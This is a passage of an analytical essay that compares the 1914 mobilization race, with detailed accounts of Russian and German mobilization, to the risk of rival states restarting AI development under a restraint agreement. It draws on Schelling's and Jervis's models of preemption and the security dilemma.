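# Mobilization Races: The 1914 Crisis and the Restart of Restricted AI Programs

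## Mobilization, AI restraint and the danger of moving second

A state mobilizes when it calls up its reservists and prepares its army for war. In the summer of 1914, after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, the great powers of continental Europe mobilized one after another, and within days most of them were at war. Scholars of international relations have since used that crisis to describe a mobilization race, in which each side speeds up its preparations because it fears being ready second. A similar fear could arise over artificial intelligence (AI) if the United States and China agreed to stop developing more capable systems. Each would still have computers and engineers it could use to restart development, and each would watch the other for signs that it had restarted.

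Both cases raise the question of when military or technical preparation makes an attack more likely. Often it does not. During the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, European armies had nearly three quarters of a million more men than their normal peacetime numbers, according to Stevenson (2016) in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, but no general war followed. The danger must therefore depend on how a state prepares, or on what its rival can see of those preparations, and not on readiness alone.

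### How an army of 1914 got ready

The continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. Conscripts trained for a few years, went home, and stayed liable to recall. When they were recalled, according to the National Archives' *Timetable to mobilisation*, each man rejoined his unit, the units joined their brigades, and the brigades filled out the armies. Guns, horses, fodder and field kitchens traveled with them, nearly all by train. In Austria-Hungary, a reservist showed a yellow call-up card, saw a doctor, and then collected a uniform and a weapon. *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, calls the scene a more or less wild confusion, but within a few days mobilization had added 1.5 million men to the 415,000 already serving. In France, according to *A Popular History of The Great War*, the army took over the railways as soon as the mobilization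 notice went up. Trains took the men to their depots and then to the frontier.

Mobilization proper brought units up to wartime strength. The last stage, called "concentration," then moved them by rail to the zone from which they would fight. In principle, an army could complete mobilization without beginning concentration.

Railways made mobilization fast. The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, calculated that a single line could carry eight trains a day in 1870 and 40 by 1914, while the capacity of a double line rose from twelve to 60. The French plan called for 4,278 trains and nearly three million men. General staffs spent years on such timetables and left no room for improvisation, because they believed that whichever power finished first could strike before the other was ready. Only Russia, of the great powers,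 had ever tried such a mobilization in practice.

Two alliances tied these armies together. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and France and Russia since the early 1890s, so a call-up in one country concerned at least three others. Britain stood somewhat apart. It had no conscription and, according to the National Army Museum, about 700,000 trained soldiers, including reservists and part-time Territorials. Stevenson argues that in the last years of peace the two blocs competed mainly to train more men and mobilize faster, and only secondarily over new weapons.

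### What an AI agreement would hold back

Here, a restraint agreement means an agreement between rival states to halt or limit the development of more capable AI. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training is the computation that sets or improves those numbers, and inference is running a finished model for its users. Both need compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations.

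One detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they get more capability out of the same chips. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

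People could keep using existing models, and the chips that run them would resemble a reserve army. A chip used to answer customers' questions today can often help train a new model tomorrow, just as a reservist can be called up from a civilian job. For Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts with telling these two uses apart, and they expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to do so.

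### The threshold for moving first

The standard account of the fear of being second comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagines taking a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both the burglar and the householder would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either could then shoot in self-defense, even though neither wanted to attack.

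A small calculation shows what drives this. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that moving first costs a state F, that being caught second costs it L, and that peace costs nothing. Let P be the probability that the rival is about to move. A state that waits will lose L with probability P and otherwise lose nothing, so that on average waiting costs P × L. Moving costs F for certain. Waiting is therefore the better choice as long as

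P × L < F, which is to say P < F/L.

With F = 40 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.40, so the state will not strike at a 30 percent chance of attack. If its warning becomes slower, a surprise attack would do more damage, and L might rise to 160. The threshold would then drop to 0.25, and the same 30 percent chance would be a reason to strike, even though the rival had done nothing.

(Schelling's own formula is more general. It sets the odds of an attack against the cost of wrongly attacking divided by the cost of wrongly waiting. Here those costs are 40 and 60, which gives odds of two to three, or 0.40 again.)

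F and L can also stand for harms other than war. For a state under a restraint agreement, F could be the harm from restarting first and wrecking the agreement, and L the harm from discovering that the rival restarted months ago.

When both states have a threshold, a weakness in one can make the other unsafe. Suppose A and B each believe there is a 30 percent chance that the other will move for reasons of its own, whether out of ambition or by mistake. Each has a threshold of 40 percent, so both wait. Then B loses part of its warning network and its threshold falls to 25 percent, which gives it reason to move. If A knows B's new threshold, it can work this out, and its estimate of the chance that B will move rises from 30 percent to near certainty. That is far above A's own threshold, so A has to move too, although nothing about its own position has changed.

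Oddly, A should therefore want to repair B's warning network, as Schelling himself concludes. He compares the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A state can also gain by reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, provided its rival can see that it has done so.

Schelling had set out to show that small fears would reinforce each other and grow gradually, but his first model did not show this. When both sides calculate, and both know the basic probability that the other will attack irrationally, either both attack or neither does. In his example, a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both wait. If one side's chance rises to 80 percent, both attack.

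He recovered the gradual spiral by adding an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and on a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will ask for less evidence before it "retaliates," which makes an attack by mistake more likely. Its rival notices and lowers its own standard of evidence. To use invented numbers again, suppose each side's chance of moving is 0.10 plus 0.5 times the other's chance. The two then settle at 0.20 each. If both become jumpier and the multiplier rises to 0.8, they settle at 0.50 each, which is above the threshold of 0.40.

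These conclusions are all deduced from the assumption that the players calculate. Schelling warned that such results might be a good approximation of real behavior or a caricature of it, and we can tell which only by examining the cases.

The calculation also covers only preemption, which means acting first because the rival is believed to be about to act. Preemption is easily confused with preventive war, which means starting a war now because the rival is expected to be stronger later. P hardly matters to the preventive motive, which can hold even when the rival has no plans to act soon. By 1914 the German general staff had a preventive reason for war. France and Russia had agreed in 1913 on new railways that by 1917–18 would carry Russia's mobilized divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), describes how scholars have read Germany's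 lead in mobilization as a "wasting asset," worth less each year it went unused.

The difference matters because each motive calls for a different remedy. Proof that the rival's trains are still in their sheds will calm a government that fears an attack tomorrow, but not one that fears the balance of power in three years' time. In practice the motives mix. Bismarck once called preventive war suicide from fear of death, yet he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment.

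### Telling defense from offense

Both remarks appear in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which explains why states with no wish to attack can still frighten each other. In the security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis defines it, many of the means by which a state increases its own security reduce the security of others. For example, a navy built to protect a state's trade can also blockade its neighbors.

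Jervis thinks the strongest driver is how much a state would lose by being exploited, which is close to L in the calculation above. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. People often disagree about whether their state is in that position, and Jervis's example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program believed the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took a lead. Its advocates believed catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. The two camps could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the program.

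Two further conditions decide how hard the dilemma bites. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage. The other is whether a rival can tell them apart. Jervis combines them into four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be secure enough |
| They look different | Aggression is possible, but it gives warning | Doubly stable |

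Offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart because most weapons serve both purposes. Jervis suggests asking whether a thing can move into enemy territory and whether it depends on surprise. A fortress can't advance, so a state that relies on fortresses poses little threat to others. A railway can carry troops to defend a border or to invade, and it carries freight the rest of the year. Gavin makes the same point about computer networks, whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish until someone uses them as weapons.

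Jervis puts Europe before 1914 near the doubly dangerous corner, chiefly because its leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win. The war showed that trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage on land. At sea, the same governments in the same crisis expected no gain from rushing. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns would inflict heavy losses on a fleet attacking a defended harbor, and when war came each fleet prepared to defend itself.

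Jervis goes further and says that with a correct understanding of the technology, Europe would have been in the doubly stable corner. This seems to conflict with his remark a few pages earlier that for most of the period between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have told offensive strategies and weapons from defensive ones. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that better-informed governments would have built more forts and planned fewer invasions. If so, how threatening a mobilization looked depended on war plans as well as railways.

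### Five questions to put to each case

Gavin warns that historians have challenged the older belief that mobilization schedules caused the war, so it would be a mistake to treat 1914 as a settled lesson and apply it elsewhere. It is safer to break the mechanism into questions and ask them about every case, including 1914. Most of the illustrations below come from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) excerpts at length.

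1. Does moving first pay? This is the gap between F and L. Schelling imagines the powers of 1914 as islands, with a hundred miles of rough water between every pair of enemies. Defenders could have sunk the troopships on the way over, and even an aggressor would have tried to goad the other side into sailing first. He does allow that a little danger can be useful, in the way that a canoe may be safer than a rowboat if it makes quarrelsome passengers sit still.

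2. Can a rival tell preparation from attack? If not, every precaution raises the rival's estimate of P. Moving a city's people into shelters before a nuclear war would protect them. A government that planned to strike first would want to do exactly the same.

3. Can a state pause or reverse its preparations? Schelling likens halting a mobilization to halting rush hour at Grand Central. Bombers that took off on a false alarm and then turned back would land short of fuel and with tired crews, less ready than if they had never left. A government has to weigh that before it recalls them.

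4. Can it sustain its readiness? Some early missile designs used refrigerated fuel and could not stay fueled for long. Once fueled, such a missile would soon become less ready than before, so the cost of being caught second would climb by the hour and the threshold would fall with it, whatever the rival did.

5. How long do leaders have to decide? Time is what lets a government find out whether P is really high. If missiles must leave the ground within fifteen minutes or be lost, leaders who receive an ambiguous warning can start a war by mistake or risk losing their means of reply. Missiles in submarines, which can survive a first strike, spare them that choice. Schelling thought the benefit would reach the other side as well, since a rival who knows that you can afford to wait has less reason to hurry.

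## Russia's mobilization in July 1914

Russia was the first great power to order general mobilization in 1914, calling up its whole army and not just the part facing one enemy. The decision took six days. On 24 July ministers agreed in principle to a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and on the 26th they began secret preparations across European Russia. On the 29th the tsar, Nicholas II, approved general mobilization but withdrew his approval that evening. He approved it again on the 30th.

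Much of the hour-by-hour account comes from one witness, General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the mobilization section of the Russian general staff. He wrote his memoirs in exile in Belgrade after the Whites lost the civil war. The German archivist Frantz, who summarized them in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*, believed that the Russian order had unleashed the war. Neither man was neutral, but Dobrorolsky carried the key telegram to the telegraph office himself.

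### A threat meant for Austria

Gavrilo Princip shot the Austrian heir, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, in Sarajevo on 28 June. Vienna blamed Serbia, and its minister in Belgrade delivered an ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July. Serbia had 48 hours to accept every point, according to the first telegram in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), the Russian government's own collection of documents.

Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, received the text of Austria's ultimatum to Serbia seventeen hours after it was delivered, which left 31 hours before the deadline. He told the public on 2 August that some of the demands were impossible to carry out and others were incompatible with the dignity of an independent state (Sazonov 1914, in *The July Crisis*). He also believed that Austria was using them to try to dominate the Balkans.

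On 24 July the ministers agreed in principle to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts. They left out Warsaw, which bordered Germany as well as Austria. The tsar confirmed the decision the next day, with conditions. The evidence for these conditions comes from Karl Helfferich, a German politician who wrote *The genesis of the great war* to prove that Russia had started it. Yet he quotes a report that the council of 25 July would mobilize thirteen army corps only if Austria used force against Serbia. According to the report, Sazonov would choose the date and could go on negotiating even if Belgrade fell.

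Sazonov saw partial mobilization as a diplomatic tool that would frighten Austria without giving Germany reason to feel threatened, and that he could hold back until he needed it. On 27 July he was still talking to the German ambassador about building "a golden bridge for Austria." How much he would have conceded is unclear. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg compares the "golden bridge" remark with a cable Sazonov sent to Paris at about the same time, which rejected in advance any French pressure for moderation.

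### The Period Preparatory to War

A mobilization needs a public order, because reservists have to know that they must report, but much of the work can start earlier. In March 1913 Nicholas had approved a regulation for the Period Preparatory to War, a stage of diplomatic tension in which the army would get ready to mobilize. According to Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, the period could be declared only after the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs agreed that war was inevitable, an extraordinary cabinet meeting examined their decision, and the tsar gave final approval.

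The government put the regulation into force on 26 July. The army recalled troops from summer camps to their barracks, cancelled officers' leave, and put fortresses near the frontier on alert. If the ministers followed the regulation to the letter, they had already given up on peace. More probably they applied it loosely, as a precaution, since Sazonov was still seeking a diplomatic settlement a day later.

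Historians dispute how close this came to a hidden mobilization. The Russian historian Konstantin Tarasov reviews the argument in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as provocation?", 2023), an introduction to Dobrorolsky's memoirs. According to Tarasov, Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning found that the measures begun on 24 and 25 July covered every kind of readiness short of mobilization itself. They found no orders on those days to move units toward the border, and no such movements by rail.

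That difference is real, but it would not have reassured a German officer much. The measures shortened any mobilization that might follow, and they applied on the German side of the empire as well as the Austrian. Trachtenberg adds that the Russians tried to keep them secret, which suggests they knew the risk. He also cites a Russian document of November 1912 that recommends "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy's fears while the army prepared. The document dates from an earlier crisis, so it can't prove what Sazonov intended in this one, but it shows that the tactic had been proposed before.

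### Why a slow army starts early

Russia's reservists lived far apart and its railways were thin. The general staff had also moved 128 infantry battalions from the border regions to the interior, so more of the army had farther to go. Sergeev gives the staff's estimates:

| Forces | Days needed |
|---|---|
| Russia, 1911 estimate | 16–18 |
| Russia, 1913 estimate | 13–15 |
| Russian reinforcements from the Caucasus and Turkestan | 40 |
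| Germany, against Russia | 12 |
| Austria-Hungary, against Russia | 16 |

A slow army that waits for its rival to begin mobilizing is certain to be caught half-ready, and it can only avoid this by starting first. Russia's first day of mobilization was 31 July and Germany's was 2 August. Counting from those days, Russia would have been ready between 12 and 14 August and Germany on 13 August, so even with a two-day lead, Russia would have been ready at about the same time as Germany.

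To a German planner, the same two days looked like lost time. Germany's war plan depended on beating France while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day Russia gained left Germany less time to do so. Both governments could therefore describe their actions as catching up.

### Half an army or all of it

Partial mobilization was flawed because the general staff had no plan for a war against Austria alone, a problem Sazonov does not seem to have grasped until late. Both of its plans sent armies to the German front. Plan A, for a Germany busy fighting in France, sent two armies there, and plan G, for a Germany that attacked Russia first, sent three.

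On 24 July General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of the general staff, sent for Dobrorolsky and the papers on partial mobilization. Dobrorolsky told him that partial mobilization would mean improvising an entirely new deployment. Unless the Warsaw district was mobilized too, the northern side of the front against Austria would lie open. Frantz adds that many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts had their assembly areas inside the Warsaw district, and that Moscow and Kazan held most of the reservists who were to fill up regiments elsewhere.

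A reservist might live near Moscow but belong to a regiment in Warsaw. If a partial mobilization calls up Moscow but not Warsaw, his regiment has no place for him yet. The staff can leave him at home, but then someone has to search the lists for men like him. If they instead put him in a regiment bound for the Austrian front, he is unavailable when Warsaw mobilizes a few days later. Trains pose the same problem, because a train carrying a Moscow division southwest cannot also carry another division west.

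Dobrorolsky's later memoirs were more precise. According to Tarasov, he said in them that the staff could have mobilized the four districts without delay, and that disaster would have come only if a general mobilization had to follow. His argument was therefore less technical than it first sounds, because it depended on a guess about Germany. Partial mobilization was clumsy but workable if Germany stayed out, but if Germany came in, Russia would meet the stronger enemy with its men and trains in the wrong places. Dobrorolsky thought war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary was the most likely outcome, given how close the two allies were, and he advised accordingly.

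According to Frantz's summary, a reform under way in 1914 would have let each district mobilize on its own, and the staff hoped to have it working by the end of the year. The partial mobilization that Sazonov wanted in July might have been possible by the winter.

Yanushkevich soon came to share Dobrorolsky's view but could not persuade the tsar. For the next few days, the foreign minister and the tsar relied on an option that the general staff believed might wreck the army. According to Trachtenberg, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings but let Sazonov know through informal channels how weak Russia was.

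### The order signed, stopped and sent

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Sazonov, until then an optimist by Dobrorolsky's account, told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable and that the army should not wait any longer. That evening the staff drew up two orders for the tsar's signature, one for partial and one for general mobilization.

Nicholas was meanwhile writing in English to his cousin, the German emperor Wilhelm II, and the two signed themselves Nicky and Willy. In his first message in *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, sent at 1 a.m. on 29 July, the tsar asked for help and predicted that he would soon be "overwhelmed by the pressure" forced upon him and driven to measures that would lead to war. He presumably knew by then what his generals wanted.

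Later that morning Yanushkevich gave Dobrorolsky the order for general mobilization, signed by the tsar, with 30 July as its first day. It still needed the signatures of three ministers, which took most of the day to collect. Tarasov recounts two of the visits. The interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, was praying in his office. The navy minister, Ivan Grigorovich, could hardly believe what he was reading and said the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany.

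In the afternoon the German ambassador brought Sazonov a warning from Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg that if Russia continued its mobilization measures, Germany would have to mobilize too, and a European war could then hardly be prevented. Berlin may have hoped that this would stop the Russians, but Sazonov's ministry took it as a threat. At eleven that night a ministry official told the French ambassador that, because of the German ambassador's imperious language, the government had decided to mobilize the thirteen corps against Austria and to begin general mobilization in secret.

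The warning can't have been the whole cause, because the tsar had signed the general order that morning, before the ambassador delivered the warning. It probably hardened Sazonov, but it had a different effect on Nicholas. At 8:20 p.m., in a message printed in Historia.ro's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, he asked Wilhelm to explain why the ambassador's tone was so different from that of Wilhelm's own friendly telegram. He also proposed referring the Austro-Serbian dispute to the international court at The Hague.

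At about 9:30 p.m. Dobrorolsky was at the central telegraph office, ready to transmit the order for general mobilization, when Yanushkevich telephoned and told him not to send it. The tsar had changed his mind, apparently after another telegram from Wilhelm, and wanted partial mobilization instead. That order went out around midnight. Dobrorolsky went back to Yanushkevich's office and showed his dismay. Yanushkevich passed on a message from Nicholas that the soldiers had done all they could to obtain general mobilization, and that the tsar took full responsibility for deciding against it.

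The reversal did not reach everyone. Earlier on the 29th, Yanushkevich had telegraphed Warsaw that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization and that the formal order would follow. Frantz assumes that other districts received the same notice. At Grodno, on the side facing Germany, General Scheidemann mobilized his corps on the 30th, probably because he mistook the notice for the formal order.

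At 1:20 a.m. on 30 July, Nicholas sent Wilhelm another telegram, which was meant to reassure him but did great harm. Nicholas wrote that the military measures now in force "were decided five days ago for reasons of defence on account of Austria's ..." That was true of the agreement in principle and roughly true of the Period Preparatory. Wilhelm took the telegram as a confession that Russia had been mobilizing behind his back for five days while asking him to mediate.

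During the morning Yanushkevich pressed Sazonov again, this time with a political argument. He warned that if Russia stopped at partial mobilization, Wilhelm might extract a promise of neutrality from France, then declare war and catch the Russians unprepared. Sazonov took this argument to the tsar. Nicholas was reluctant to take moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths, and Sazonov answered that Russia had to meet the war fully armed. Dobrorolsky remembered hearing of the tsar's consent at about one o'clock, but in other accounts the audience began only at two. The order for general mobilization went out a few minutes after six that evening.

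The tsar signed, cancelled and again signed the mobilization order within a day and a half, which suggests that he had not already decided on war. Dobrorolsky's best-known sentence seems to contradict this, because in the usual English translation it says that after the decisions of 24 and 25 July "the war was already a decided thing." But Tarasov checked the Russian and found an impersonal, fatalistic phrase closer to "the war was already foreordained," which English historians knew through French or German versions. In context, it could even mean that Germany had settled the matter. Tarasov also suspects that the general exaggerated his own foresight.

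### What Berlin saw

The Germans noticed the secret measures almost at once. On 26 July Bethmann wrote to his ambassador in London that Berlin expected Russia to call up several classes of reservists immediately, which he said would amount to mobilization. This expectation was premature. The next day, after a talk with Sukhomlinov, the German military attaché in St. Petersburg judged more accurately that Russia had probably not ordered complete mobilization but that its preparations were very far advanced. He thought the Russians sincerely wished for peace but also wanted time to negotiate and to go on arming, which fairly describes what they were doing.

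By 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was writing that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us." Ulrich Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976, online 2008), a study of the reports that reached men like Moltke, concludes that the army in Berlin had more and better information on the Russian measures than the published diplomatic papers reveal. This makes the generals' demands for a response look less like an excuse for war, although generals who already wanted to fight could also have used accurate reports to justify it.

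Many of the diplomats thought that Russia was bluffing. On the morning of 29 July, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that things looked a little more peaceful because nobody had heard of a decisive Russian step. At about that time, Dobrorolsky was receiving the signed order for general mobilization in St. Petersburg. Another Bavarian diplomat wrote that even on the 30th, Bethmann could not tell whether the Russian and French measures were a bluff.

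Secrecy therefore served Russia badly, because enough leaked to alarm the soldiers in Berlin but too little was public to convince the civilians that Russia would fight for Serbia. Sazonov made this worse on 29 July when he solemnly assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany, a claim Trachtenberg calls "certainly untrue." Once the Germans had evidence against one such assurance, they had less reason to believe later ones.

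Partial mobilization was the only step Russia took openly, and it came closest to having its intended effect. The news shook Bethmann, who pressed Vienna early on 30 July to accept a negotiated settlement. But *The First World War* recounts that the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, thought it imperative to respond with the complete mobilization of both Austria-Hungary and Germany. Russia had no way to signal to only one of the two allies, and the same step made Germany more cautious and Austria-Hungary less so.

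Russia's general mobilization was hard to misread. According to the German White Book in *The July Crisis*, Berlin learned of it on 31 July and gave Russia twelve hours to stop its measures against both Germany and Austria-Hungary.

### The five questions for Russia

1. Did moving first pay? Attacking first did not, and nobody in St. Petersburg proposed it. Mobilizing first did, mainly as protection against being late. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses Russia in 1914 as his example of a state that mobilizes to forestall another's mobilization. For Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, the incentive depends on how secretly a state can move, how far a secret start shifts the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift would let it take or hold. Russia's secrecy lasted a few days at most, so it stood to gain only a few days. It thought those days valuable because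 it feared for the open frontiers of Poland.

2. Could a rival tell preparation from attack? With partial mobilization, yes, to a degree. The choice of districts pointed at Austria, and anyone with a map could see that Warsaw was missing. The Period Preparatory gave no such clue. Neither did general mobilization, since even the plan aimed mainly at Austria placed two armies opposite Germany.

3. Could Russia pause or reverse? Until the telegraph office began sending, one telephone call was enough. After that it became much harder. On 31 July Nicholas told Wilhelm that stopping was technically impossible, but he gave his word that his troops would make no provocative move while talks with Austria continued. Those were separate matters. A mobilized Russian army could stand still behind its own border, and the tsar was offering exactly that. Wilhelm had only his cousin's word for it.

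4. Could Russia sustain its readiness? Probably for some weeks, and it would have grown stronger in the meantime. Troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan would keep arriving until about the fortieth day. Unlike Schelling's fueled missile, a mobilized Russia could afford to wait and negotiate. For Germany this was no comfort, because the longer the talks lasted, the more Russians there would be at the end of them.

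5. How long did the leaders have? They had hours for most decisions, and on 30 July they chose to have fewer. When Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich with the tsar's consent, both men remembered the call that had stopped the order the night before. Give your orders, General, Sazonov said, by Dobrorolsky's account, and then disappear for the rest of the day.

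## Germany's war plan and the last days of peace

Germany was the last of the four main continental powers to order general mobilization in 1914, about an hour after France. It was also the only one with no plan for mobilizing and then waiting. A mobilized Russian army could stand behind its own border for weeks, but the German schedule sent troops into neutral Luxembourg on the first day and against the Belgian fortress city of Liège on the fourth night, before most of the army had boarded its trains.

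### Two wars, one after the other

Because France and Russia were allies, German planners expected to fight both but did not think their army could beat both at once. Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the general staff until 1906, proposed to fight France first and then Russia. According to *World War I*, a Military.com article on Schlieffen, he believed that Russia would need at least six weeks to mobilize, and he wanted to destroy the French army in less than 45 days. Trains would then carry the German army across the country to meet the Russians.

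Six weeks is 42 days, so the plan had almost no slack even on Schlieffen's assumptions. Those assumptions were out of date by 1914, when the Russian staff expected to need only about two weeks for all but its most distant reinforcements.

His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, saw that Russia had recovered but kept the basic idea. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) reprints what survives of the army's deployment orders. Under the schedule for 1913–14, seven armies, with 23 of the 26 regular army corps, would go west and one army would stay in the east. In the same volume, the historian Annika Mombauer quotes Moltke's argument from December 1911 that France had few reserves of men and could hardly go on after losing the first great battles, while Russia could retreat into its interior and drag the war out.

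Terence Zuber, an American historian, has argued that the Schlieffen Plan was a postwar invention and that Germany's deployment in 1914 was defensive. Mombauer's reply is convincing, especially about the deployment. In December 1912 Moltke told Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg that an offensive against France would require Germany to violate Belgian neutrality, and he did not claim it would only forestall a French invasion. Germany did plan to stay on the defensive in Lorraine and East Prussia, in order to free troops for the attack through Belgium.

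### Why Liège could not wait

France had fortified its border with Germany, so the German armies would go around the fortresses. Schlieffen had wanted to cross the southern Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke dropped the Dutch route because he feared a blockade and wanted a neutral Netherlands as a "windpipe" for Germany. The two northernmost armies, about 600,000 men with their horses and supplies, would then have to squeeze through the gap between the Dutch border and the Ardennes. According to *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), the gap was sixteen kilometers wide and ran through Liège, a city surrounded by a dozen forts. Erich Ludendorff, head of the staff's mobilization and deployment section, drew up the plan to seize the city.

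The schedule for 1913–14 set the raid on Liège for the night between the fourth and fifth days of mobilization. Five infantry brigades would attack without waiting for the rest of the army. If they failed, three divisions would try again around the tenth day. If Liège still held out on the twelfth, the First Army would march through the Netherlands after all.

Moltke thought surprise essential. Van Evera reports that Moltke wrote before the war that the attack could succeed only if it came at once, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. In November 1914, Moltke said he had mainly hoped to capture the railway from Aachen to Liège undamaged.

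Either way, Belgium's precautions gave Germany a reason to hurry. Belgium would mobilize if Germany did, and would strengthen Liège as an ordinary part of mobilizing. Stevenson adds that the garrison would also grow over the next few years under a Belgian law of 1913. Jervis thought fortresses like Liège were the kind of defense least threatening to others, yet the better Belgium defended Liège, the sooner the Germans would want to attack it.

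### A timetable with one destination

The army's railway timetable kept mobilization and concentration apart. As *Railroads Mobilization-4* explains, "mobilization transports" served the first stage and "war transports" the second.

A companion page, *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, puts the first stage at 20,800 transports, peaking between the third and fifth days. Civilian traffic stopped on the third day. War transports began on the evening of the fifth day and ran until the fourteenth. Each day, 563 trains of 54 cars, averaging 30 kilometers an hour, crossed the Rhine on fifteen bridges. By the middle of August they had brought forward more than two million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of material.

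A rough sum shows how tightly this fitted together. An army corps needed about 140 trains, a reserve corps 85 and a cavalry division 31. For the forces that the 1913–14 schedule sent west, this gives

23 × 140 + 11 × 85 + 10 × 31 = 4,465 trains.

At 563 trains a day, the move west would take eight days, and the timetable allowed about nine. Units from Pomerania and Silesia, in eastern Germany, traveled away from Russia, the nearer enemy, and took up to four days to reach the western border.

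Until April 1913 the staff also maintained a schedule called the "great eastern deployment," for a war in which France stood aside at first. Moltke stopped updating it because he no longer believed that France would ever stand aside, which left Germany with one deployment for every war. In the schedule for 1914–15, the staff called partial mobilization impossible because the preparations of all the army corps depended on one another. If Russia alone declared war, German diplomats would have to force France to say whether it would fight. The military plan thus included an ultimatum to Paris before anyone knew what the dispute would be about.

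### What the chancellor knew

According to Van Evera, the planners kept the Liège raid so secret that Bethmann, the navy chief Alfred von Tirpitz and possibly even the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, were unaware of it. But Moltke had told Bethmann about Belgium in a memorandum of December 1912, so *Railroads During Mobilization-5* can't be entirely right when it describes the politicians as uninformed in advance about the violation of Belgian neutrality. Bethmann also understood that the army would want to strike quickly if Russia mobilized. He most likely knew the route and the general need for haste, but not that the first blow had to fall within four days.

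The army's procedures made this kind of ignorance likely. Under the 1913–14 schedule, the staff would tell the Foreign Office what to demand of Belgium by word of mouth, and only once political tension had become serious. The Belgians, however, had heard about the route from Moltke himself. At Potsdam in November 1913, he pressed King Albert to let German troops through, which made the king more determined to keep them out.

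### From Moltke's warning to the ultimatums

On 29 July Moltke sent Bethmann an appraisal of the crisis (Moltke 1914, published in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). In it he predicted the whole chain of mobilizations. If Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia, it would have to mobilize the other half of its army for protection against Russia. A clash with Russia would then be inevitable, and Germany would have to mobilize to save its ally. Russia would mobilize its remaining military districts, claim that Germany was attacking it, and bring in France. The result would be "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe." Moltke asked the government to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France would risk war.

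He got one link wrong. Russia called up its remaining districts before Germany mobilized, so it was Germany that could present itself as the threatened party. The historians in Jervis and colleagues still disagree about how far Germany was really reacting to Russia.

On 30 July, while Chancellor Bethmann was pressing Vienna to negotiate, Moltke, the German chief of staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize, warning that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse." But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first, although Van Evera notes that he favored haste at other moments. If Falkenhayn was right, Germany could have waited a few days in the east, but it had much less time to spare at Liège.

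Reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July. At about 1 p.m. the government declared an "imminent danger of war" (*drohende Kriegsgefahr*), Germany's nearest equivalent to the Russian Period Preparatory to War. The army began guarding the border and the railways but did not yet call up its reserves.

Germany sent two ultimatums later that day. Russia had twelve hours to stop its military measures, and France had eighteen to say whether it would stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. If France agreed to stay neutral, the German ambassador had secret instructions to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a guarantee. Bethmann told his ambassador in Paris that mobilization would inevitably mean war. In St. Petersburg he threatened only that Germany would mobilize, which a Russian minister might still have taken to mean that the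 German army would wait behind its border.

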